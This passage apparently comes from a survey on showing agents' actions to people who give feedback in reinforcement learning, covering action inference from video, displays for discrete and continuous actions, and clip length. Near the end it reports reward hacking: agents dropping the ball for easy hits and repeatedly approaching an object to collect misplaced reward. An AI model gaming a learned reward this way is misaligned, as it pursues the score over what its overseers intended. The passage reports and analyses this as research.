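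Minecraft also animates the player's hand during an attack, so a viewer can see the action before it has any result. Without the animation, chopping a log would be hard to spot at first, because the player has to hit the tree for three seconds before the log breaks.

A high overall score can hide failures on particular actions, as Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pixels to Keys*. They trained models to infer presses of five keyboard keys in two games: Trackmania, a racing game viewed from behind the car, and Cyberpunk 2077, a shooting game viewed through the character's eyes. Each model saw five frames, covering a quarter of a second.

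They scored each key separately, using

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of presses the model found, $FP$ its false alarms and $FN$ the presses it missed. Suppose a player holds a key in 100 of 1,000 frames. A model that never predicts the key is right in 90% of frames, but its $F_1$ is 0.

| Key | Use in Trackmania | $F_1$ in Trackmania | $F_1$ in Cyberpunk 2077 |
|---|---|---|---|
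| W | Accelerate | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| A | Steer left | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| S | Brake | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| D | Steer right | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Space | Reset the car | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| All keys, plain accuracy | | 94% | 91% |

The plain accuracies are close, but four of the five keys were harder to recover in Cyberpunk 2077, even though the model for that game had more than twice as much training footage. The games differ in many ways, so we can't identify a single cause from the table. In the failures the researchers examined, the view often moved for reasons unrelated to the keys, such as weapon recoil or a hit from an enemy.

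Their Trackmania errors are good examples of hidden actions. One car was stuck against a barrier and reversing to the right, but the camera's movement led the model to predict forward and left. Another driver braked in mid-air, which had no immediate effect, and the model missed it. The researchers also mention steering into a wall, which may change only the angle of the wheels.

Pillai and colleagues suspect that their model also partly learned what drivers usually do, though they say this needs further checking. They compared it with a typical model trained to play Trackmania, which has to predict the next keys without seeing their results. That model scores about 0.9 on accelerating and 0.8 on steering, not far below the figures in the table. If they are right, even the scores in the table overstate how much of each action is visible.

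### The number of actions and the visibility of their effects

These cases show that an agent can have few actions with hidden effects, or a great many with visible ones.

| | Effects easy to see | Effects hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Few actions** | Moving a Breakout paddle in mid-screen | Braking in mid-air in Trackmania |
| **Very many actions** | Typing into a form on a web page | Applying torques in HalfCheetah |

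Agents that operate computers have some of the largest action spaces. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes an inverse dynamics model that compares the screenshots before and after an action. It predicts the type of action, any text typed, and the position of a click on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points. Typed text usually appears on the screen. A click that opens a menu must have landed on the menu's button, though nobody can tell exactly where on the button. A click on an empty part of the page may leave no trace.

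*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) shows the same unevenness. Its model detects clicks, drags, scrolls and typing in screen recordings, and Pillai and colleagues quote its $F_1$ as 0.86 for scrolling, 0.14 for presses and 0.78 for all actions combined.

The Farama Foundation's software can run Atari games with continuous actions, in which the agent gives the joystick's angle, how far to push it, and a number for the fire button. The software converts these numbers into the same events as the ordinary buttons. In this mode Breakout has infinitely many actions, yet the paddle still only goes left, goes right or stays. A viewer can't recover the exact angle, but the angle affects the game only through the event it triggers.

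How easily people can infer a robot's actions depends largely on what the action numbers represent. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) uses an inverse dynamics model that takes two frames several steps apart and predicts the joint actions in between. These actions appear to be target positions, since the method corrects the wrist by calculating which joint angles would put it in the right place. The correction was needed because the model's wrist predictions were too inaccurate. Viewers can see roughly where an arm has moved to, so position commands should be much easier to infer than torques.

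The rule proposed by Metz and colleagues is correct for a paddle in mid-screen and for HalfCheetah's torques, but wrong for the other two cells of the table. A larger action space makes inference harder if it fits more actions into the same range of results, because neighbouring actions then look more alike. Nobody can identify a torque of 0.63 from a video, but a person may only need to tell gentle movements from violent ones, which is sometimes possible.

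None of these experiments tested people. Baker and colleagues' model learned from more hours of labelled play than most viewers will ever watch, and it could use changes too small for a person to notice. But people know that an agent whose car is stuck against a barrier will probably try to reverse. A program's success suggests that the video contains clues to the action, provided the program isn't just guessing the usual action. People might still miss those clues, or they might recognise actions that a program can't.

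Experimenters could easily test whether people can infer actions by showing them clips of the agent, asking them to name the action at a marked moment, and checking their answers against the agent's log. They should report the results separately for each action. They should also include moments when the agent did something unexpected, so that viewers couldn't score well by guessing what a sensible agent would do.

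### When actions can stay hidden

Viewers don't always need to know the actions. A person with an outcome goal cares only about what happens, such as how far the robot runs, while a person with an action goal cares about what the agent did to get there, such as how hard it drove its motors. HalfCheetah's standard reward combines both kinds of goal.

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors goals based on outcomes, instructing them to choose the clip in which "better things happen". For the cheetah, this meant running to the right as fast as possible, and for a robot arm, keeping a green dot on the arm close to a red target.

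This feedback worked even though people couldn't see the torques. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents on most of the robot tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, from which the researchers had removed the torque penalty. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. So people can give useful feedback on continuous control when the goal is a visible outcome, even if they can't infer the continuous actions.

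The outcome has to appear in the clip. Suppose an agent in a shooting game wastes its ammunition, and the clip ends before the gun is empty. A viewer who only cares whether the agent survives can't see that the wasted shots have put it in danger. The designer could add an ammunition counter and leave the actions hidden. Pillai and colleagues mention that pressing a key can change limited resources and inventories without any visible sign.

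When a goal concerns the agent's actions, the display has to show the action itself or something that records its effect, such as a running total of HalfCheetah's control cost.

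## How can actions be drawn, from three buttons to continuous control?

Actions are easiest to draw when an agent has only a few of them. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for experts who train deep Q-networks on Atari games, mainly Breakout. A deep Q-network is a neural network that receives the last few frames and estimates, for each action, the reward to come if the agent takes it. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a small share of random moves that help it explore. Experts use the tool to find faults in training, not to give the agent feedback.

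### Counting Breakout's actions

Two of the tool's four designers describe charts of the same kind in a patent application, *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning* (Gou, Yang and Zhang, 2019). In their example, training runs for 200 epochs, each with 250,000 learning steps and 25,000 test steps. The charts cover the test steps, during which the network stays fixed.

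A stacked area chart covers the whole of training, with a coloured band for each action. If a band widens, the agent is choosing that action more often. A pie chart gives the shares for one epoch, and a row of stacked bars gives them for each episode in that epoch. Pointing at a slice of the pie highlights the same action in every bar. (Metz and colleagues describe the pie as covering one episode and the bars as covering all of training, which doesn't match the patent application.)

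These charts can reveal an agent that has started to stay still almost all the time, but they don't show the order of its actions. Fifty moves left followed by fifty moves right take the paddle across the screen and back, while a hundred moves alternating between left and right keep it jittering in one place. Both sequences produce a pie chart that is half left and half right.

### The paddle's path, coloured by action

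To show the order of actions, the designers considered drawing each action as a coloured circle along a line. They also considered winding the line into a spiral to save space, but spirals of different lengths are hard to pack together. Neither design showed where the paddle was.

The final design shows the paddle's position over time as a curve, with coloured marks along it for the actions. According to Gou and colleagues, the tool can estimate the position by counting moves, because about five moves left take the paddle from its starting point to the left wall and about three moves right take it to the right wall.

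The colours show which action the agent is taking at the left wall, where "left" and "stay" look the same in a video. The curve alone is also ambiguous there, because it is flat whether the agent stays, fires or keeps pushing into the wall. In one such stretch, the colours show that the agent was mostly still pressing left.

Users can switch on further layers. Background bars mark random actions and rewards, a small symbol marks each lost life, and shaded areas show the network's reward estimates. Clicking on the marks plays the matching clip, and a bar under the picture shows the colour of the current action. An expert can find a strange stretch on the plot and watch what happened.

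An epoch of 25,000 steps is too long to read at once, because on a plot 1,000 pixels wide, each column of pixels would hold 25 actions and their colours would merge. Users can zoom in or search for a pattern. The tool writes the actions as a string of digits and searches it like text. A "hesitating" pattern, for example, is at least five alternations between left and right, with or without pauses.

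The digits are only labels. In the slides by Wang and colleagues, 2 means right and 3 means left, while the patent application reverses them. A designer shouldn't plot such digits as heights on a graph, because a line rising from 1 to 3 would suggest that the agent passed through 2, and no action lies halfway between "fire" and "left".

The plots helped the designers improve an agent. They saw that some random moves freed it from a useless loop, while others interrupted a deliberate move and cost it a life. They then replaced the fixed rate of random moves with an algorithm based on detecting patterns. The slides report averages over ten runs of 25,000 steps:

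| Rule for random moves | Random moves | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 5% | 1,269 | 4,199 |
| Fixed rate of 2% | 492 | 3,781 |
| Pattern detection | 503 | 4,899 |

Pattern detection earned about 17% more than the 5% rule and 30% more than the 2% rule. The slides don't include the variation between runs, so some of the gain could be luck. Still, experts found something in the coloured plot that they could act on. The result doesn't show whether the plot would help someone rate a clip.

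*ReLVis* (Saldanha et al., 2019) criticises the tool for being specialised to one environment with a small, discrete action space. The path plot depends on the environment as much as on the number of actions. It works because a paddle's single coordinate fits on one axis. An agent that moves in two dimensions would need two curves, or a map on which time is harder to read.

### When there are too many colours

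With four actions, a designer can space the colours 90 degrees apart on the colour wheel. The Atari console's full set of 18 actions reduces the spacing to 20 degrees, and several neighbouring colours will look alike, especially on small marks. Viewers would also have to memorise 18 colours or keep checking a legend. Those who can't distinguish red from green would confuse colours with far fewer actions.

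Many large sets of actions are combinations of a few controls, so an overlay can show them with one light per control instead of one colour per combination. The 18 Atari actions come from four directions and one fire button, so five lights in a corner of the screen are enough. Up-right with fire turns on three of them. Minecraft's 20 keys and buttons have $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million, but need only 20 lights.

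A button overlay is easy to understand but hard to follow at full speed. The Atari clips of Christiano and colleagues show about 15 actions per second, so a single press would light up for less than a tenth of a second, and the viewer would also have to watch the game. The designer can slow the clip or keep the last second of presses on screen as a strip with one row per button. The buttons don't need different colours, because each has its own row.

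The designer must also decide on which frame the button lights up. If "left" lights up on the frame the agent received before choosing, the paddle moves one frame later. That is the right frame for judging whether the choice was sensible. In a moving clip, though, viewers will probably find it more natural if the button lights up as the paddle moves.

Some action sets have no such structure. An agent that picks one of 200 products has 200 unrelated actions, so neither colours nor lights will help. The simplest display is the product's name.

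### Arrows for two or three numbers

Continuous actions can't each have a colour or a light, but two numbers that describe a movement can form an arrow. If the action is $(u_1, u_2)$, the arrow points in that direction and has length

$$\lVert u \rVert = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}.$$

A command to move a robot's hand 21 mm right and 28 mm up becomes an arrow 35 mm long. If the designer draws it to the same scale as the scene, its tip marks where the hand should end up.

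The viewer also needs to know what counts as a large action. A circle around the arrow can mark the maximum, so that an arrow reaching halfway to the edge means half strength. This works only if the limit is the same in every direction. If the horizontal and vertical parts of the action can each range from −35 to 35, the possible actions fill a square whose corners are 49.5 from the centre. In a circle large enough to include the corners, the strongest push straight to the right reaches only 71% of the way to the edge, so a viewer might think the robot could push harder. A square outline would avoid this.

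A picture from one camera loses depth, so an arrow drawn in three dimensions can look shorter than it is. An arrow that points 60 degrees out of the image plane looks half its true length, and one that points straight at the camera looks like a dot. A second view or a printed length can fix this. Rotations need a curved arrow, and opening or closing a gripper needs its own symbol, so a full command for a robot hand can clutter the picture.

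### The red arrow in a test with novices

In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) collected feedback through an interface that shows the position of a robot arm's hand as a black dot on a grid, its action as a red arrow, and the largest possible action as a red circle. The person gives the action a reward by dragging a slider.

Twenty novices, in two groups of ten, rated eight pairs of position and action for each of two tasks: moving the hand to a point and moving it to a line. Both groups then practised on the first task, but only one group saw a blue bar showing the ideal reward beside their own slider. At the end, everyone repeated the original tests.

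The ideal rewards came from a known formula. For the first task it works out as

$$j = -0.01\,(d^2 + m^2),$$

where $d$ is the hand's distance from the target and $m$ is the length of the arrow, both in millimetres. If the hand is 30 mm from the target and the arrow is 20 mm long, the reward is −0.01 × (900 + 400) = −13. The direction of the arrow makes no difference, so a move straight towards the target and a move straight away from it both get −13.

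The learning algorithm still learns to approach the target, because it also adds up later rewards. After the move towards the target, the hand is 10 mm away and the distance penalty at the next step is 1 point, whereas after the move away it is 50 mm away and the penalty is 25. People who give extra reward to an arrow because it points the right way are judging where the action leads, which the algorithm will count again. A red arrow may encourage this mistake because it makes direction very easy to see. Sun and colleagues call the rule counterintuitive and devote one of their practice stages to it.

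In the guided group, the error in people's rewards for the first task fell by 83%, and the error in the path of a robot trained on those rewards fell by 89% (p = 0.013). The other group didn't improve significantly. On the second task, for which nobody had received guidance, the guided group's rating error fell by 64% and the robot's path error fell by 70%. The abstract presents the 70% fall as an improvement, but with p = 0.27 it could easily be chance.

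The p-values for the ratings also look too small. The paper reports about $10^{-13}$ for the first task, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a p-value below about 0.002 with one before-and-after difference for each of ten people. The analysis presumably counted all 80 ratings separately. Ratings by the same person are not independent, so the result is less certain than the p-value implies, though an 83% drop is still large.

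These results don't isolate the effect of the arrow, because both groups apparently saw the same dot, arrow and circle. The difference between them came from the guidance. The unguided group's results suggest that seeing an action clearly isn't enough when people don't know how the reward is supposed to work. Measuring the arrow's effect would require giving two groups the same guidance and showing the arrow to only one.

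People can also supply actions. Ten more participants learned to give the correct action for each position instead of a reward. On the first task, the robots they taught followed the ideal path more closely in runs of up to about 2.8 seconds, while robots taught with rewards did better in longer runs.

### Plotting each number against time

An arrow shows one moment, but some faults appear only over many steps. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) compared a neural network with a short program written by the paper's algorithm, each driving a car in the racing simulator TORCS. On the training track, the network steered very irregularly, while the program steered smoothly. On a new track, only the network crashed before finishing a lap.

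The irregular steering was visible in their video, but a plot also shows the amount of steering. Metz and colleagues cite the paper for its plots of continuous actions against time. In such a plot, smooth driving gives a gentle curve and irregular driving gives a zigzag. A histogram could miss this difference because it only counts values. It would be identical for a driver whose steering alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 on every step and one who holds +0.2 for half the clip and −0.2 for the rest.

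Plots can also show actions that are hard to see in a video. The alternating torques that barely move a HalfCheetah joint on screen would make a plotted line jump from one edge of the plot to the other at every step. The plots for two clips being compared need the same vertical scale, because if the software stretches each curve to fill its box, an oscillation of 0.01 looks as large as one of 1.

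Vizarel, by Deshpande and colleagues, offers the same linked line plots and highlighting for actions as for states. Highlighting the numbers that vary most works better for actions than for states, provided the actions share a range. All six HalfCheetah torques run from −1 to 1, so their variation can be compared against a single threshold.

Six curves are already a lot to read beside a moving robot. A more compact option is a heat map with one row per joint and one column per time step, where the colour of each cell shows the torque. Zero could be grey, positive torques orange and negative ones blue, with darker shades for stronger torques. A two-second HalfCheetah clip would fill 6 × 40 = 240 cells. Colour fails for 18 separate buttons, but it works here because viewers need to learn only one scale. They can't read exact values from it, but they can see when one leg uses much more torque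 than the other.

Most people still wouldn't know whether a torque of 0.6 at the knee is right at a given moment. They can use these plots to judge jerkiness, effort or imbalance, but not to choose a better torque. If the question is only about effort, the designer can replace the six curves with one curve of the summed squared torques.

### From joints to the movement of a hand

Another option is to convert the action into terms that people already understand. Take a flat robot arm with two links, each 0.3 metres long. Its joint angles are $q_1$ at the shoulder and $q_2$ at the elbow, and its hand is at

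$$x = 0.3\cos q_1 + 0.3\cos(q_1+q_2), \qquad y = 0.3\sin q_1 + 0.3\sin(q_1+q_2).$$

Suppose the upper arm points right and the forearm points straight up, so $q_1$ is 0 and $q_2$ is 90 degrees. For small changes in the angles, in radians, the hand moves by

$$\Delta x \approx -0.3\,\Delta q_1 - 0.3\,\Delta q_2, \qquad \Delta y \approx 0.3\,\Delta q_1.$$

The command "shoulder +0.1, elbow −0.1" means little to most people. The formulas turn it into $\Delta x = 0$ and $\Delta y = 0.03$, so the designer can draw an arrow showing the hand moving up 3 cm. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by defining the action as a change in the hand's position.

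The conversion can discard information. An arm with more joints than it needs can swing its elbow while its hand stays in place. The hand's arrow then has zero length, even if the elbow is about to hit someone. A designer could add an arrow at the elbow.

Torques are harder to convert because their effect depends on the robot's speed, its weight and whatever it touches. The video already shows the movement that followed, so drawing it would add little. When the torque itself matters, it's better to show it as effort.

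Once people can see a continuous action, they can call it good or bad. Exactly the same action never occurs twice, so the learning algorithm can't keep a tally for each pair of state and action the way the Advise algorithm does. In *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Sheidlower, Short and Moore present CAIR, an algorithm for this kind of feedback. They describe it as the first interactive method for continuous actions that can outperform leading reinforcement learning algorithms early in training.

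The tests of CAIR used two simulated robot environments and heuristic teachers, simple rules that stand in for people. These rules use the action's exact numbers, so they need no display. The result suggests that good-or-bad feedback can be enough to teach continuous control, but it doesn't show whether people would give the right answers from an arrow or a plot. Someone who can't distinguish a push of 0.60 from one of 0.65 is judging a range of similar pushes.

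### Clicks and text

An agent that operates a computer can have a vastly larger action space than HalfCheetah and still be easier to follow, because people already know how to read positions and words but would have to learn to read torques. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points gives the agent a million places to click, but the designer can show the chosen one with a single mark on the screenshot. There are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space, but anyone who knows the language can read one in a second or two.

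The mark for a click should go on the screenshot taken before it, since the button may have disappeared afterwards. A ring is better than a solid dot, which could cover the button's label. Naming the button also helps, because a small error in position can mean clicking "Send" instead of "Save". Scrolling, waiting and keyboard shortcuts have no position on the screen, so they need a line of text.

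Reviewers using the *Just Do It!?* interface have to distinguish each action from the agent's written reasoning. If the agent writes that it will save a draft but then clicks "Send", they should judge the click.

People can read an action without understanding its consequences. For example, someone who doesn't know a command may approve it without realizing that it deletes a folder. For such actions, the designer could add a plain description of the effect or list the files that would be deleted.

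Hidden actions are hardly a problem when a language model writes an answer. Metz and colleagues note that one can treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The state is then the text so far, and each action adds to it. A person who reads the answer therefore sees every action in order, without any extra display.

### The action taken and its alternatives

Most of these displays show what the agent did, but a designer can also show what else it might have done. For Breakout, three bars beside the frame are enough to show the probabilities of left, stay and right. For a continuous action, the designer can draw the chosen action as an arrow in a strong colour and the alternatives as a fan of faint arrows.

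The display must make clear which action the agent took. If it took an unlikely one, a viewer who looks only at the longest bar will judge the wrong move. A deep Q-network adds to the confusion because its four numbers are estimates of reward, not probabilities. In the tests that Gou and colleagues describe, the agent can also make 5% of its moves at random instead of following these estimates, and the tool records which ones. Raters don't need to know this to judge whether a move was bad, but they do need it to judge the agent's skill, because a random move is little evidence of that.

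Charts of many states can also mislead by hiding how certain the agent is in each state. Vizarel can plot the distribution of actions for a group of states that the user selects. If the chart shows half left and half right, the agent may be undecided in every state, or it may be certain of left in half of them and certain of right in the others. The user needs the action probabilities for individual states to distinguish these cases.

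Probabilities also don't show whether a move is good, since an agent can assign 99% probability to a bad one. Raters who see a high number might even trust the agent over their own judgment. It makes more sense to use the probabilities to choose which moments to show people, and to hide the numbers while they answer.

*Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presents PolicyExplainer, an interface that lets people without expertise in reinforcement learning ask why the agent took one action and not another. To answer, it fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state's features, to the agent's choices, then shows which features led to the action. The tree only approximates the policy, so an explanation can be wrong where the two differ.

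Mishra and colleagues tested the interface on a taxi task, a box-stacking robot and HIV drug recommendations, and they report that it promoted trust and understanding better than text explanations. More trust isn't always an advantage when collecting feedback, because someone who has just read a plausible reason for a bad move may be less likely to mark it down.

### Announcing an action before it happens

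A display can also show an action before the agent carries it out. The general framework in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) allows for this by giving the agent a separate channel for information about its action that may not be visible in the environment. A robot could use this channel to light up an arrow, look towards the object it is about to pick up, or draw its planned path in a person's augmented-reality headset.

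Announcing the agent's next move on the frozen Breakout frame, for example with the label "next: left", would stop the trainer from judging the previous move instead.

The timing also changes what people judge. If they see an action after it happens, they know how it turned out and may condemn a sensible choice because of bad luck. People who see it beforehand can judge only the choice, but they have to predict the result themselves. That is easy for a click on "Delete", which they can still stop, but nearly impossible for a torque.

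Fast agents leave too little time to show people actions in advance. HalfCheetah acts every 0.05 seconds, so a one-second warning would have to cover 20 actions. The agent normally chooses each action only after receiving the latest observation, so it hasn't chosen those 20 actions yet. The designer could run a simulation ahead and draw the predicted path, but the real robot may do something else. If people rate the preview, the system should attach their answer to the previewed actions, not to whatever the robot did afterwards. An agent that operates a computer can wait for an answer.

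The encodings below suit different action spaces, and most of them still lack a test with people giving feedback.

| Action space | Example | How to draw the action | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few separate actions | Breakout's four actions | Coloured marks on a plot of position against time | Needs a single coordinate that matters | Experts used it for debugging |
| Combinations of buttons | Atari's 18 actions | One light or one row per button | Hard to follow at full speed | Design reasoning |
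| Many unrelated choices | Picking one of 200 products | The name of the choice | Takes time to read | Design reasoning |
| One continuous number | Steering a car | A line plot against time | Splits attention between plot and video | Researchers used it to compare agents |
| Two continuous numbers | Moving a hand in a plane | An arrow inside an outline of the limit | May draw attention to direction when size matters | Novices used it, but no comparison without it |
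| Three continuous numbers | Moving a hand in space | An arrow with a second view or printed length | Looks short when it points at the camera | Design reasoning |
| About four to ten numbers | HalfCheetah's six torques | One line plot per number, or one curve for total effort | People can't tell which torque would be better | A debugging tool offers line plots |
| Dozens of numbers | A humanoid robot's motors | A heat map, or arrows on the hands and body | Loses exact values or some joint movements | Design reasoning |
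| Positions on a screen | Clicking on a web page | A ring on the screenshot from before the click | Doesn't show the consequences | Reviewers see screenshots with the action, but no comparison of displays |
| Text | Typing a command or writing an answer | The text itself | The reader may not understand its effect | Reviewers read actions as text, but no comparison of displays |

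## What does video show well, and how long should a clip be?

Video is the usual way to show people a segment of behaviour. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most systems that ask for comparisons use pairs of segments, though some early ones used single states or actions. Video is probably so common because it takes designers little work. Atari games and robot simulators already draw every frame, so the same code can make clips in any of them, whereas a plot of the paddle's position in an Atari game can't be reused for a robot. Designers can't do this for an agent that recommends products, because there is nothing to film.

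People also need little training to spot a limp or a stumble, and they don't have to know which joint caused it. *MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that trains simulated people to move by controlling virtual muscles. The tool makes videos automatically after training because, in the developers' experience, jittery movement and unnatural postures are hard to detect from numerical scores. They built it for designers who want to test interfaces, not for collecting feedback, and they didn't compare video with other displays for spotting these problems.

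For continuous control, a clip shows the movement but not the torques or contact forces. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans. Participants said they would consider power use and contact force if the interface provided them. People can also miss things that a video does show. For example, one participant didn't notice the can bumping the table.

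### Two clips and four keys

The interface Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 became the model for many later ones. It showed two clips, each one to two seconds long, and people pressed an arrow key to choose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". They answered in three to five seconds on average, so a whole experiment took 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time. The question format closely followed earlier work by Wilson and colleagues, who had tested it only with simulated answers.

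The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which covered 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. Watching two clips one after the other takes three seconds, so someone who answered in three to five seconds had little time to rewatch either one.

### Clips against single frames

Christiano and colleagues trained reward models for the robot tasks on comparisons of either clips or single frames, with 700 answers in each case and five runs per task. Clips led to much better agents, and the researchers concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They left out Atari because their Atari reward model needed several frames at once.

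A program gave all the answers in this test, always choosing the segment with the higher true reward. It used the exact reward, so its answers weren't affected by the fact that a still picture hides a robot's speed. The test therefore shows that the reward model learns more from an answer about a clip than from an answer about a frame. It didn't measure whether people judge clips more accurately, though that seems likely for any task that involves speed or balance.

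The researchers also found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. A comparison of two 30-step clips covers 30 times as many frames as a comparison of two single frames, but each comparison produces only one answer.

The researchers chose the clip length based on how long people took to answer. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips the answer time grew roughly in proportion to the length. They aimed for the shortest clip in that proportional range.

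A hypothetical example shows why this is sensible. Suppose people need 3 seconds to compare a pair of clips that are each up to 1.5 seconds long, and twice the clip's length for longer clips.

| Clip length | Time per answer | Answers per hour | Seconds of behaviour per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 s | 1,200 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 s | 3 s | 1,200 | 1.5 |
| 15 s | 30 s | 120 | 15 |

Lengthening a clip from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds gives people 15 times as much to judge without reducing the number of answers they give. Beyond 1.5 seconds, every extra second reduces that number.

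Earlier systems by Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole trajectories (complete runs of behaviour). Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long on average. This isn't a fair test of clip length, because Akrour and colleagues worked on much simpler tasks and gave their reward models hand-coded features.

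*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) varied the segment length from 1 to 20 steps in simulations. Depending on the conditions, longer segments helped a lot, a little or not at all. Formulas supplied the answers here too, so the simulations don't account for the time people spend watching or the details they forget.

### When the outcome comes just after the end

A short clip may stop before the agent's behaviour has its effect. For example, suppose two Breakout clips each cover steps 0 to 24. In clip A, the paddle only just reaches the ball at step 20, and the clip ends before the ball breaks a block at step 30. In clip B, the ball breaks a block at step 5 and the paddle heads the wrong way from step 18, but the clip ends before the ball drops past the paddle at step 28.

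Suppose a person values a broken block at 1 and a lost ball at −5. The clips show one broken block in B and none in A, so the person chooses B. Ten more steps would show a broken block in A and a lost ball in B. The totals would then be 1 for A and 1 − 5 = −4 for B, and the person would choose A.

The answer for B trains the reward model to score B's steps higher, including those in which the paddle moves the wrong way. Other clips can correct this. If clips can start at any step, 25 clips include the moment the ball is lost, and 15 of these also include the wrong turn ten steps earlier. In general, $k-d$ clips of $k$ steps show both a mistake and a result $d$ steps later. If the gap is 25 steps or more, no 25-step clip shows both.

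The reward model can still be useful if no clip shows both the wrong turn and the lost ball. Once the model gives a low score to losing the ball, the agent can learn by trial and error which turns lead to it. So it is reasonable to tell people to judge only the events in the clip. Someone who also marks down the wrong turn would count the lost ball twice, the same mistake that novices could make with the red arrow.

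A clip can miss an event entirely or show only part of it. In their Atari instructions, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it started, but as definitely bad if the clip might contain even one frame of the agent dying.

A short clip can leave out information people need to judge an outcome if its value depends on what happened earlier. A cleaning robot that returns to its dock has done well if the floor is clean and badly if it gave up after a minute. If the clip shows only the dock, the two cases look the same. The designer could lengthen the clip or add a caption such as "floor cleaned: 40%". The reward model would also have to receive this information, or it would give both cases the same score.

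### What a long clip blurs

Longer clips make it harder to tell which moment determined a person's answer, because the comparison formula uses only each clip's total predicted reward. If the ball is lost in a single step, that step makes up 4% of a 25-step clip but only 0.4% of a 250-step clip, so the reward model needs many more comparisons to identify it in the longer clip.

Even a 25-step clip leaves some uncertainty about when a reward was earned. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared learned rewards with the games' true scores. With simulated answers, the two generally matched better when added up over 1,000 steps than over 25. The paper warns that an agent can exploit badly timed rewards in some games. For example, if a reward model gives points for approaching an object as well as for collecting it, an agent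 could earn points by approaching it repeatedly.

People also have to combine everything in a clip into one judgment. In one clip, a robot arm might touch its target for half a second and then swing far away, while in another it stays at a medium distance throughout. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer the steadier clip. If people need such a rule to judge 1.5-second clips, they will need it even more when clips last 15 seconds.

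Longer clips are more useful in games where points are rare. If each step independently has a 1% chance of scoring, the chance that neither of two single frames contains a point is about 98%. It falls to about 60% for two 25-step clips and about 13% for two 100-step clips. When neither clip contains any points, the person has little basis for choosing between them. Ibarz and colleagues found that in sparse games such as Private Eye, a high proportion of the simulated answers were ties for this reason.

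### How often people make mistakes

Ibarz and colleagues kept the 1.7-second Atari clips but chose them at random, because picking the pairs on which several reward models disagreed hadn't improved their results. A full experiment used 6,800 answers. They assume a rate of 750 answers an hour, or 4.8 seconds per answer, so the experiment would take about nine hours of work.

Their contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added mistakes to simulated answers at different rates, error rates of 5% to 10% had only a minor effect in most games but were very damaging in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. The training formula allows for a 10% chance of a random answer. Half of random answers are correct by luck, so this covers an error rate of only 5%, the lower end of what they observed.

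Mistakes also reduce the information in each answer. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, that maximum falls to about 0.53 bits, so 750 answers an hour give at most about 400 bits. A longer clip that takes twice as long to judge is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the information per answer, which is possible only if people find the short clip very confusing.

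That may have happened in Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops on tiles to change their colour. Christiano and colleagues found that their agent couldn't beat the first level with human feedback, and they suspected that short clips of the game were hard to judge. Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward model trained on people's answers didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two within 25 steps, while a model trained on simulated answers did. Over 1,000 steps, both models matched the score well. People may have missed the second tile, or seen it and not cared.

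In Breakout and Pong, people prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the reward model sometimes rewarded dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Short clips may have contributed by showing many hits without the points that followed, but the researchers attribute the problem to people's priorities and didn't test other clip lengths.

### Speed, pauses and loops

Slowing a clip down gives people time to notice brief events, but it also changes how the movement looks. At half speed, a falling robot seems to fall under a quarter of normal gravity, so a hard landing looks soft. Half speed is useful for checking whether a foot touched an obstacle, but people should watch at normal speed to judge how natural a gait looks. When people compare two clips, both should play at the same speed.

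Speeding up a clip saves time on long, uneventful segments. HalfCheetah takes 20 steps a second, so at four times normal speed the clip would need 80 frames a second to show every step. A screen that shows 60 frames a second has to drop some of them, and the viewer could miss a trembling joint.

Pausing lets people inspect a position or count objects, but it hides motion. Looping repeats a short event without extra clicks, but the jump from the last frame back to the first can look like something the agent did. A brief blank between repeats helps.

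The designer also has to decide whether to play two clips together or in turn. Playing them together halves the viewing time and suits obvious differences, such as which robot gets further. But people can look closely at only one clip at a time, so they may miss a slight stumble in the other. Playing them in turn lets people give each clip their full attention, but they have to remember the first one. Always playing the left clip first could also bias the answers, so the software should vary the order.

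The FARPLS interface by Lyu and colleagues shows two videos, with one button that plays both and separate controls for each. Each video shows a complete run, up to eight seconds long, of a robot arm moving a can. Other buttons mark key moments, such as a collision or the robot picking up the can. Clicking on a collision loops that part of one video. Clicking on the pick-up loops it in both, so the two pick-ups appear side by side even if one happened two seconds later than the other.

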